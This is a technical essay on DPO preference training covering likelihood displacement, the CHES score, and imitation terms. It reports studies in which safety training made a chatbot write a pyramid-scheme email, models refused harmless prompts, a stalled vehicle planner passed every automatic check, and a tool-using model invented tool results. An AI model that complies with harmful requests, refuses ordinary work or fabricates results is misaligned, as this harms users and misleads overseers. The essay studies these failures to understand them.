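The term $a$, which depends on the lengths of the vectors, is never negative and raises the chosen token's probability. The next term lowers that probability when the chosen token's unembedding resembles that of the rejected token. The sum lowers it when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction $W_w - W_l$. Displacement occurs when these reductions outweigh $a$.

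Training shifts $h$ along $W_w - W_l$, so this direction also determines which other tokens gain most. Suppose each unembedding had just two coordinates, one for agreement and one for everyday use, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is (1, 1). Adding this vector to $h$ raises the logit of "Yes" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged and lowers that of "Never" by 2. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes the negation and leaves a direction that favours "Yes". A separate update to the unembeddings raises the logit of "No", but it may not be enough to stop the probability of "No" from falling.

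Real unembeddings have thousands of coordinates, but the measurements are consistent with this account. In every model and pair that Razin and colleagues checked, the component of $W_w - W_l$ orthogonal to the chosen token's vector was larger than the component along it. In Gemma-2B, with "No" as the chosen token and "Never" as the rejected one, the orthogonal component had a length of 3.14 and the other had a length of 0.16.

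### The CHES score

For responses of many tokens, the hidden embeddings along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues prove a second theorem in which the chosen response falls faster when its hidden embeddings align with those of the rejected response. The exact formula weights every pair of positions by a coefficient. About 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set them all to one. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

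$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' expression for the change in the chosen response, except that its sign is reversed and hidden embeddings replace gradients. It takes much less compute, since it needs only one pass through the data and no training.

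To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. As predicted, the higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of the chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring group, it rose. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement. One counted the edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the other compared only the final hidden embeddings.

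The raw score is biased towards long rejected responses. Nearly all hidden embeddings have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and gets a high score whatever it contains. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data using a version of the score that divides by the lengths of the responses.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

The most serious example of displacement comes from an attempt to make chatbots refuse harmful requests more often. Razin and colleagues trained two chatbots, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 85% of about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour. Both models already refused most such prompts. Each model generated two answers per prompt, and an automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise,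 a reward model chose between them.

DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. In one example, Llama had twice refused to write an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

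The pairs caused the problem because, for over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as in the "No" and "Never" experiment. The remedies were to add an imitation term on the chosen answers, to use new pairs in which people had labelled one answer a refusal and the other not, and to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

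| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO plus imitation, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with imitation |

The imitation term stopped the damage and made the chosen refusals more likely. Filtering raised the refusal rate further, even though the chosen refusals became much less likely. The displacement that remained after filtering was probably benign, because the policy can lose one wording of a refusal while gaining others. A fall in the chosen log-probability is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure harm. The imitation term makes that log-probability rise instead of fall while leaving in the pairs that train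 the wrong behaviour.

The task suited filtering because the lowest-scoring pairs tended to combine a refusal with a compliant answer, the distinction the training was meant to teach. There were only about 18 such pairs, and when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the data, refusals fell again. A dataset without such a clear contrast might have few pairs worth keeping. The researchers also used the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, so a lower rate might do less damage. They do not claim that displacement is usually catastrophic, and note that DPO has improved many chatbots.

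### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The "sentiment" example depends on both the unequal push and the shared parameters. The word loses probability because the push is stronger in the context where it is less likely, and because the two contexts share a representation. Yan and colleagues similarly attribute the chosen response's fall in probability to the tokens and patterns it shares with the rejected response.

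For single-token answers, the probability of the chosen token can fall when training can also change the hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues observed falls of up to 0.96 in this setting. If the hidden embedding is fixed, the probability rises, as Yuan and colleagues prove and Razin and colleagues also conclude.

Squeezing competes with these accounts if it is offered as a full explanation, because the push on the chosen token cancels it in the simple setting where Ren and Sutherland derived it. Jian and colleagues still argue that when the chosen response loses probability, most of that probability goes to whichever response was already the most likely. They asked a Qwen model for 11 × 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out its most likely answer. That answer gained probability, as they predicted, but so did the correct answers, so the experiment does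 not show where probability goes when the chosen response falls. The rule also cannot cover a chosen response that is already the most likely one, as "No" was at 0.85.

Other researchers had attributed displacement to small networks, large datasets, pairs with few differing words or the supervised training before DPO. None of these is necessary, since Razin and colleagues produced it in a model with 8 billion parameters on one prompt, with and without prior supervised training. Some of them can still make it worse. A response preferred for one prompt may be rejected for another, and even pairs with no response in common can interfere if their hidden embeddings are similar. Kim and colleagues observed this interference between related responses when they trained on many pairs at once. The explanation based on similar pairs has held up best, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*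 (2026) still calls displacement a critical problem of DPO-like methods and links it to pairs that the model represents as similar.

Yan and colleagues expect pairs sampled from the policy itself to cause less trouble, because the rejected responses start out more likely and take longer to reach the steep part of the slope. But the refusal experiment used such pairs and still failed badly. A policy with settled habits tends to produce two similar answers, which weakens one cause of displacement but strengthens the other.

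The push against rejected responses can also help. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the DPO loss into a part that raises chosen responses and a part that lowers rejected ones. They measured whether each part moved the policy towards the answers it would eventually give at successive points in training. On prompts from a related but different dataset, the chosen part did so early in training and the rejected part did so later. Removing either part during the phase when it moved the policy away from those answers lowered the final model's win rate against other answers. They conclude that the effect of a single update, which is what the squeezing account describes, does not reliably predict the effect of a whole training run. The theorems on displacement have the same limitation because they give the direction of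 change at one moment, and the "No" and "Never" runs show how quickly that direction can change.

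## Why preference training can produce over-cautious policies

Displacement made two chatbots refuse harmful requests less often, but preference training can also make a policy over-cautious, so that it stops, refuses or abstains where a competent expert would act. If safety decides most comparisons, inaction wins many more of them than it loses, because a stopped car rarely hits anything and a refusal contains no harmful instructions.

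### How a score can favour stopping

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, rank candidate paths partly by the score of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, and $DAC$ is 1 if it stays on the road. $EP$ measures progress along the route from 0 to 1, $TTC$ is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision, and $C$ is 1 if the ride is comfortable. Suppose a parked van blocks part of the lane and the planner has three options, all of which are comfortable, stay on the road and cause no collision.

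| Plan | Progress | Time to collision | Full score | Score without progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pass with little room | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Pass with enough room | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Without the progress term, no plan scores higher than stopping. Even with it, stopping scores higher than the tight pass, so a preference pair made from those two plans would teach the planner to stop. A pair in which the roomy pass beats stopping would teach it to pass, but that pair can be made only if the roomy pass is among the candidates. Similarly, if judges score a chatbot's responses only on harm, a refusal scores at least as well as any answer, even when the question is harmless.

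The full score doesn't strongly favour caution, though. If a collision reduces it to zero, stopping has the higher expected score only when passing with ample room carries a collision risk above 39%. Shang and colleagues trained one planner on this score alone. It scored 85.9 out of 100 for progress, compared with 77.5 for a planner that only imitated human drivers, but it had the worst collision score of the four versions they compared.

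An imitation term penalises stopping heavily if its target is a human who drove on. Suppose the human passed the van at a steady 8 metres per second, and the loss compares eight points spread over four seconds. The stopped plan has a mean squared error of 408 square metres, while a plan that follows the human's line at 90% of the speed has an error of about 4. If the planner starts from the 90% plan, its DPO loss is 0.693 and can fall by no more than that. Switching to the stop adds about 404 to the imitation loss, which raises the combined loss at any imitation weight above 0.002.

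This protection depends on which path the imitation term copies. If it copies the chosen path of each pair, and that path is to stop, the imitation and preference losses both push the planner to stop. As Shang and colleagues point out, the squared error also penalises lagging behind the human as much as running ahead, although only running ahead risks a rear-end collision when the human brakes hard.

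### A stalled car with no violations

Automatic checks can miss inaction. Li and colleagues tested their planner twice in one day on the small electric vehicle in Kashiwa. The vehicle completed the course in the first run, but in the second it crept 72 metres at no more than 0.23 metres per second, then stopped and did not recover. The table shows, for each part of their driving-quality check, the share of recorded moments that broke at least one rule.

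| Recording | Hard safety | Driver-like conduct | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 0.1% | 2.1% | 37.7% |
| Planner, first run | 0.8% | 5.2% | 47.7% |
| Planner, stalled run | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The stalled vehicle scored better than the human on all three parts. Most of the rules concern collisions, harsh braking, sideways forces and jerky movement, and a vehicle that barely moves breaks none of them. The driver-like part includes a check for a stuck planner, but that check did not flag this run. Li and colleagues later added a check of the whole recording that reports a failure if the average speed is below 0.5 metres per second and the vehicle is stationary at least 95% of the time.

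When this stall happened, the vehicle was running an adapter, a small set of added weights, that the researchers had trained directly on a reward, so DPO did not cause it. The default version of that reward already included a progress term and a "stop bias" term. The cause of the stall remains undiagnosed.

The run still matters for preference training because every rejected path in their separate DPO study had failed the same check. A stalled path that passed the check could therefore never be rejected, so no pair would teach the planner that stalling is bad. The planner had to learn that from the human drives used as the chosen paths and from the imitation term, which trained it to copy them.

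A planner can also score well on sideways displacement, another of the metrics, while making little forward progress. One method for adapting the planner to new regions achieved a low displacement, but its plans covered only 12 metres in eight seconds, compared with about 164 metres for the standard planner.

### Lost progress in planning and control

The measured loss of progress under DPO is small. Shang and colleagues first trained on pairs of the best and worst paths their planner sampled. This lowered progress from 84.0 to 83.5 and improved the scores for collisions and time to collision. They then used a rejected path that was unsafe but close to the human's. This time progress rose to 84.3, and the safety scores improved slightly more. Both versions used the same loss, so if half a point is more than noise, the choice of pairs accounts for the difference. In the scenes they illustrate,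 the DPO planner slows earlier for pedestrians and braking cars, which may be good driving rather than over-caution.

A larger effect appears in reinforcement learning. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun et al., 2026) uses GRPO, which samples a group of plans and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One existing planner, trained under strict safety constraints that loosened only gradually, had a progress score of 83.7. Training for progress first and safety second raised this to 88.9, above the human drivers' 87.5, and raised the overall NAVSIM score from 90.2 to 91.8. Safety fell slightly, with the time-to-collision score dropping from 96.6 to 95.5. On the ReCogDrive planner, whose original training had favoured progress, the same schedule lowered progress from 86.5 to 85.9 and made driving safer. Changing the order and content of the rewards therefore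 made one planner less cautious and the other more cautious, without any preference pairs.

*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) also describes over-caution outside vehicles, in policies that schedule power stations and keep too many of them running. Policies trained by reinforcement learning alone produced schedules that cost 41–64% more than the optimal one. Starting from a policy that imitated a good scheduler cut the excess to 3.8%. Standard fine-tuning afterwards undid the gain, while a more conservative version preserved it. The benefit of imitation can therefore be lost if imitation only supplies the starting point. Imitation was also not enough by itself, because small errors in copying the scheduler left some demand unmet until fine-tuning added one or two units.

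### Needless refusals

Over-cautious language models often refuse harmless requests. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models only on refusals of harmful prompts. Within 10 to 30 training steps, every model was refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts. Mixing in helpful answers lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts to 14–23% in the best versions, which still refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts.

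DPO was then applied to discourage both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts. In the training pairs, a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer for harmful prompts, and a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal for harmless ones. Four models can be compared directly before and after DPO.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
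| Qwen 3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Llama 8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

The same loss and kind of pairs made Llama more cautious and the other three models less cautious. An earlier version, in which harmless prompts had two helpful answers and no refusal to reject, gave inconsistent results, with one Llama run ending up refusing 29.5% of harmless prompts and another 74.8%. There was only one run of each, and the order of the training examples was not controlled, so the cause of that gap is unclear.

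*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast between imitation and DPO in Hausa. Training a Qwen model to imitate 3,000 human-corrected safe responses raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 9.6% to 40.5%. Adding DPO cut the rate to 11.0%, but the language of the refusals deteriorated, and an automatic judge rated 94–95% of them low in quality. The model's helpfulness score on harmless prompts rose only from 0.18 to 0.255 out of 1, so many of the replies that replaced refusals were of little use. One would expect DPO to damage the text in this way, because its loss does not directly reward fluent answers.

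Correct labels do not prevent over-refusal either. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this with the same kind of gradient argument that explains displacement. Take a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about killing a computer process. Let $g_r$ and $g_h$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of a refusal and a helpful answer to it, and let $\bar g$ be the average gradient that raises refusals of harmful prompts. A small supervised step of size $\eta$ on the harmful prompts changes the log-probability gap between refusing and helping by approximately

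$$\eta\,\langle g_r - g_h,\; \bar g\rangle$$

Training on the harmful prompt widens the gap if its gradient aligns better with the gradient for refusing the harmless prompt than with the gradient for answering it. Measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat showed this alignment. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that training on harmful prompts paired with refusals raised the refusal rate above 20% on harmless prompts that looked toxic. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to models learning to associate refusal with harmless wording in the harmful training prompts.

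### Training models to abstain

A model should sometimes abstain, but it is hard to teach this without making the model less useful. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to reason and call software tools. When a question needed a tool the model did not have, the model usually invented one or made up the result.

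In their DPO data, Yin and colleagues ranked admitting that a necessary tool was missing above inventing a result. They also ranked correct use of an available tool above an evasive refusal, specifically to prevent passivity.

| Version | False tool use, no tools | False tool use, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With a written instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
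| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO made the model more honest about missing tools but cut its reward on ordinary tool tasks by about a quarter. A written instruction not to use unavailable tools had little effect. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model had become too cautious to use tools well, even when they were appropriate. This cannot be confirmed from the task reward, which does not distinguish needless refusals from badly executed tool calls. Displacement could also have lowered the probability of correct calls.

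### The loss, the pairs and the score

Most of this evidence suggests that over-caution comes from the data or the score rather than the pairwise loss. Over-refusal appears in supervised training without preference pairs, and DPO usually reduced it in the Arabic and Hausa experiments. In driving, changing the rejected paths turned a small loss of progress into a small gain, and changing the rewards, without DPO, had a larger effect.

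The evidence that the loss itself causes over-caution is weaker. Llama's rise in refusals and the fall in tool-task reward both occurred even though the pairs penalised needless refusal, so balanced comparisons are not enough to prevent over-caution. *CompassDPO* (2026) compares several forms of preference training on harmless prompts that look dangerous, and all of them led to high refusal rates. Its modified loss produced more refusals than plain DPO, and another variant, Dr.DPO, produced even more, so the form of the loss does affect how often a model refuses.

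In principle, a pairwise loss could also cause over-caution by letting probability move to refusals or stops that appear in none of the preference pairs. None of these experiments shows that this caused needless inaction.

### Timid experts, close references and pessimism

An imitation term cannot correct over-caution that is present in the examples it imitates. The Arabic models trained to imitate only refusals became almost useless within 30 steps. Imitating a competent expert may not be enough either. In Shang and colleagues' comparison, the planner trained only to imitate humans scored 77.5 for progress, ten points lower than the humans.

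A KL penalty has a similar limitation if the reference policy is over-cautious. Suppose the reference policy stops 90% of the time and drives on the other 10%, and driving on earns 1 more reward than stopping. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective still drives on only 23% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it almost always drives on. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), which fine-tunes driving planners with this kind of constraint, acknowledges that the constraint inherently limits how far a policy can move from its reference.

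Staying close to a reference doesn't by itself make a policy over-cautious. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares driving agents trained with and without a KL penalty towards human behaviour. Both completed their tasks about equally well, but only the penalised agents continued to drive like people. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the starting planner was over-cautious and served as the reference during the first stage. Its progress still rose quickly once the reward favoured progress, so the safety-first reward had evidently limited the planner more than the reference had.

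Statistical pessimism, which theorists use to guarantee performance from limited data, assigns a low value to actions that rarely appear in the data. It is also distinct from over-caution, because it does this whether or not those actions look cautious. If every recorded driver kept moving, a pessimistic planner would keep moving too, because stopping is the untested action.

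## The combined loss, its gradient and its weight

Researchers combined imitation with preference learning before DPO existed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) first trained a policy to imitate humans playing video games, then improved it using a reward model trained on both those demonstrations and human comparisons between clips of play. The demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

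In 2022 OpenAI used a likelihood term for a different purpose, to preserve a model's existing skills. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so they mixed in updates that raised the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, rather than of preferred responses or expert demonstrations.

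*SLiC-HF* (2023) put a likelihood term into a pairwise loss. In the notation of the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the loss for one pair is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

The first part pushes the two log-probabilities apart until the gap reaches $\delta$, then stops. The second part imitates a target response $y_{\text{ref}}$ with weight $\lambda$. *SLiC-HF* compares this part to the KL penalty in RLHF because it encourages the model to stay close to its supervised starting point.

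### Variants of DPO with an imitation term

Several groups added likelihood terms to DPO in 2024, mostly to stop chosen responses from losing probability. With $|y_w|$ for the number of tokens in the chosen response, the length-normalised loss of Pang and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

They tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and settled on 1, with $\beta = 0.1$.

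Liu and colleagues do not divide by length in their main formula, where a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ supplies the imitated responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The imitation weight is therefore the product of $\eta$ and $\beta$. In their experiments the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses.

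DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, has no separate imitation loss. It places a penalty inside the sigmoid, and the penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference policy. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, rewritten with the margin $m_\theta$, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[m_\theta - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]\right)\right]$$

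For driving paths, Li and colleagues use the weighted average introduced earlier, with weight $w$ on the squared distance to the chosen path and $1-w$ on the DPO loss. They selected $w = 0.5$ and found training stable for $w$ between 0.3 and 0.9.

### The push on the chosen response

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For one pair, a gradient-descent step on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ moves the parameters in the direction

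$$(\beta c + \alpha)\,g_w - \beta c\,g_l, \qquad c = \sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$$

DPO alone gives both gradients the coefficient $\beta c$. The imitation term adds $\alpha$ to the first and leaves the second unchanged. As Liu and colleagues point out, this changes the direction of the step, whereas changing $\beta$ only scales it. Raising $\beta$ therefore cannot replace the imitation term.

Cho and colleagues observe that one part of the chosen response's coefficient, the weight $c$, shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, while the other part, $\alpha$, stays fixed. The table shows the effect for $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.005$.

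| Margin | DPO part | Imitation part | Imitation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.005 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.0269 | 0.005 | 16% |
| 30 | 0.0047 | 0.005 | 51% |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 88% |

Margins of this size are plausible for long responses. In the refusal experiment described earlier, training moved the log-probability of the chosen answers alone by 20 to 59. A pair with a large margin contributes little beyond supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, because the push against the rejected response has almost disappeared as well. The loss in *SLiC-HF* makes the same change abruptly, leaving only imitation once the gap reaches $\delta$.

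The two responses share parameters, so the imitation term also affects the rejected response. For a small step, the changes in log-probability are proportional to

$$\Delta\log\pi_w \propto (\beta c+\alpha)\|g_w\|^2 - \beta c\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \propto (\beta c+\alpha)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle - \beta c\,\|g_l\|^2$$

In the earlier example, where DPO lowers both probabilities, the squared gradient norms are 1 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 1.5. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta c$ is 0.05. An imitation weight above 0.025 then makes the chosen response more likely. Above 0.083, the rejected response becomes more likely too. Above 0.2, the rejected response's log-probability rises more than the chosen one's, so the margin shrinks. All three thresholds are proportional to $\beta c$, so they fall as the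 margin grows, and a weight that is moderate at first can become too large later in training.

Pang and colleagues observed the extreme case when they trained on correct maths solutions by imitation alone. The incorrect solutions also became more likely, and ended up almost as likely as the correct ones. The combined loss raised the probability of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones.

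When the chosen response is less likely than under the reference policy, DPO-Positive gives its gradient a coefficient $1+\lambda$ times as large as the rejected response's. This is six times as large at $\lambda = 5$, the setting Cho and colleagues took from Pal's group. Above the reference probability, the method is identical to DPO. The pull is not constant, because both coefficients contain the sigmoid factor and shrink as training succeeds.

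For a planner with a squared-error term, the pull towards the recorded path grows with distance from it. The one-speed planner described earlier, which DPO alone rewards for ever higher speeds, has a chosen speed of 4 metres per second and a rejected speed of 3. If its reference plan is also 4 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weighted average of the two losses is lowest at 4.02 metres per second for $w = 0.5$, at 4.2 for $w = 0.1$ and at 6.2 for $w = 0.01$. Even a very small weight stops the speed from rising indefinitely, because the squared error grows without limit while the DPO loss can never fall below zero.

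The same term is much weaker against small oscillations. A side-to-side wobble of 2 centimetres once a second produces a peak jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of about 5 metres per second cubed, the comfort limit in the Kashiwa study, but adds only 0.0002 square metres to the mean squared error. This may be why the lowest weight prevented impossible speeds in that study but still left many uncomfortable plans.

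### How large the weight must be

Policies A, B and C from the earlier comparison show what the imitation term changes. They assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.04 and 0.8 to the chosen response, and 0.1, 0.0001 and 0.002 to the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an imitation term that uses the whole log-probability, the combined losses are as follows.

| Imitation weight | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
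|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.659 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| 0.01 | 0.661 | 0.521 | 0.491 |
| 0.1 | 0.681 | 0.811 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 3.708 | 0.712 |

Any positive weight breaks the tie between B and C. B's DPO loss is 0.170 lower than A's, but its imitation loss is higher by $\log 0.8 - \log 0.04 = 2.996$, so A ranks above B only when the weight exceeds $0.170/2.996 \approx 0.057$. This threshold depends on $\beta$, and at $\beta = 1$ it rises to 0.13 because B's advantage in the DPO loss is 0.396.

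DPO-Positive also ranks these policies correctly. At $\lambda = 5$, B's loss rises to 1.097, while A and C keep their original losses because neither gives the chosen response a probability below its reference value of 0.4. But once the chosen response is below its reference probability, the policy can offset a further tenfold fall by making the rejected response a million times less likely. If the rejected response has 200 tokens, each token's probability needs to fall by only about 7%.

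A separate imitation term sets a firmer limit. If training starts from the reference policy, the DPO loss starts at $\log 2 = 0.693$ and cannot fall below zero. Training can therefore lower the combined loss only if the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls by less than

$$\frac{0.693}{\alpha}$$

With a weight of 1 on the whole log-probability, a chosen response in a single-pair dataset can lose at most half its probability. With the same weight on the length-normalised term, the limit applies to the average log-probability per token, so the typical token can lose half its probability and a 200-token response could become $2^{200}$ times less likely. At a length-normalised weight of 0.03, the average log-probability per token can fall by up to 23, which is no practical restriction. The weights used for language models leave ample room for the loss to fall while chosen responses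 become less likely, so they work mainly by changing the direction of training.

### Why published weights are not comparable

The reported weights range from 1 to 0.005, but they multiply different quantities. Pang and colleagues give a weight of 1 to the average log-probability per token, which for a 200-token response is equivalent to a weight of $1/200 = 0.005$ on the total log-probability. The equivalent weight is 0.05 for a 20-token response and 0.001 for a 1,000-token response. The DPO term in the same loss uses total log-probabilities, so the balance between the two terms varies with response length.

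Liu and colleagues report $\eta = 0.005$ for their chat models. Their formula multiplies $\eta$ by $\beta$, so the actual weight would be $0.005\beta$, but their description of the experiments does not make clear whether 0.005 was already the whole coefficient. For a later set of models, which they tested on maths, reasoning and code, they averaged the imitation term over tokens and used a coefficient of 0.2.

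Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, tested weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best results at 0.03. Their formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but their reason for choosing 0.5 as the upper limit suggests that the code averaged over tokens. At that weight, the imitation term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. That loss is 0.693, so the unweighted imitation loss must have been about 1.4. A total of 1.4 for a 200-token response would imply an average token probability of 99.3%, whereas an average of 1.4 per token implies a much more realistic 25%.

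The table converts the weights to a common scale for a response of 200 tokens.

| Work | Reported weight | Scaling of the imitation term | Weight on total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | Divided by length | 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, chat | 0.005 | Not divided by length | $0.005\beta$ or 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, maths and code | 0.2 | Divided by length | 0.001 |
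| Yuan, Yu and colleagues | 0.03 | Probably divided by length | 0.00015 |
| Cho and colleagues | 1 | Not divided in the formula | 1, or 0.005 if the code averaged |
| Li and colleagues | 0.5 | Squared distance between paths | No equivalent |

The weight should also be compared with $\beta$, because the coefficient on the chosen response in DPO's gradient starts at $\beta/2$. In the maths experiments of Pang and colleagues, the imitation part of the gradient starts at 10% of the DPO part. For Yuan, Yu and colleagues, it starts at about 3% if they used $\beta = 0.01$, as in their main head-to-head comparison. For the chat models of Liu and colleagues, it starts at 1% for any $\beta$ if the experiments followed the formula. If 0.005 was the whole coefficient, the imitation part instead starts at 10% of the DPO part for $\beta = 0.1$ and 100% for $\beta = 0.01$.

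A planner's weight cannot be converted this way. Measuring the path in centimetres instead of metres would multiply the imitation loss by 10,000 and leave a probability-based DPO loss unchanged. Summing the error over 80 points instead of averaging it would multiply the imitation loss by 80. A weight of 0.5 for one planner is therefore a guide to the right weight for another only if both use the same units, number of points and scaling.

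### Choosing what to imitate

Most of these losses imitate the chosen response, which in the Kashiwa study is also an expert record. In their school maths experiments, Pang and colleagues add the human-written solution for each problem to the model's own correct ones, so problems the model never solves still have a correct example. In *SLiC-HF* and InstructGPT, the imitation target can be separate from the preference pair.

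A separate target protects the chosen response only indirectly. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the target's log-probability, the imitation term changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to $\alpha\langle g_w, g_t\rangle$. The effect is larger the more the two texts depend on the same features of the network. Pang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written solutions barely raised the probability of the model's own correct solutions to the same problems. Imitating the human solutions might therefore preserve general mathematical skill but do little to keep the model's own solutions from being displaced.

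Imitating the chosen response is risky when that response is poor. In the earlier example, the three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. If the only comparison this time is between $b$ and $c$, and $b$ wins, then any policy that never gives $c$ and sometimes gives $b$ is optimal under DPO. The average reward of these policies ranges from 0.5 to just under 1. Adding imitation of $b$ selects the policy that always gives $b$, which has the lowest reward in that range, 0.5, and does worse than the reference policy's 0.675. The imitation term prevents the policy from moving to bad responses that were never compared, but it also prevents it from keeping a good one such as $a$.

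The theory behind Liu and colleagues' version doesn't remove this risk. It requires the preference data to cover the responses that the term imitates, and the chosen responses meet this requirement automatically because they are in the data. Coverage makes the quality of these responses easier to estimate, but they can still be poor.

There is limited evidence on how much poor targets matter in practice. Pang and colleagues also trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where they marked a response as correct if its final answer was right. With four options, a quarter of random guesses are right, so some of the imitated reasoning was probably wrong. The method still improved the model, but the share of poor targets may have been small. The starting model answered 77.8% of the test questions correctly. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, about one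 in ten of its correct answers was luck. Lucky answers were probably more common in the training pairs, because only questions that the model sometimes got wrong could produce a pair.

Pang and colleagues caution that both responses in their pairs were already fairly likely under the model, and that the imitation term may not be necessary for pairs from other models. Chosen responses from another model usually start with a higher imitation loss, so imitating them pulls the policy further from its reference.

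### The objection that imitation takes over

Cho and colleagues argue that the weight is very hard to set. A small weight leaves DPO's faults in place, while one large enough to correct them lets the imitation loss dominate and pulls the policy away from the reference. They illustrate this with contour maps of the loss for reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the maps look much like DPO's. At a weight of 1, the loss favours the intended changes, and at 10 it favours extreme ones.

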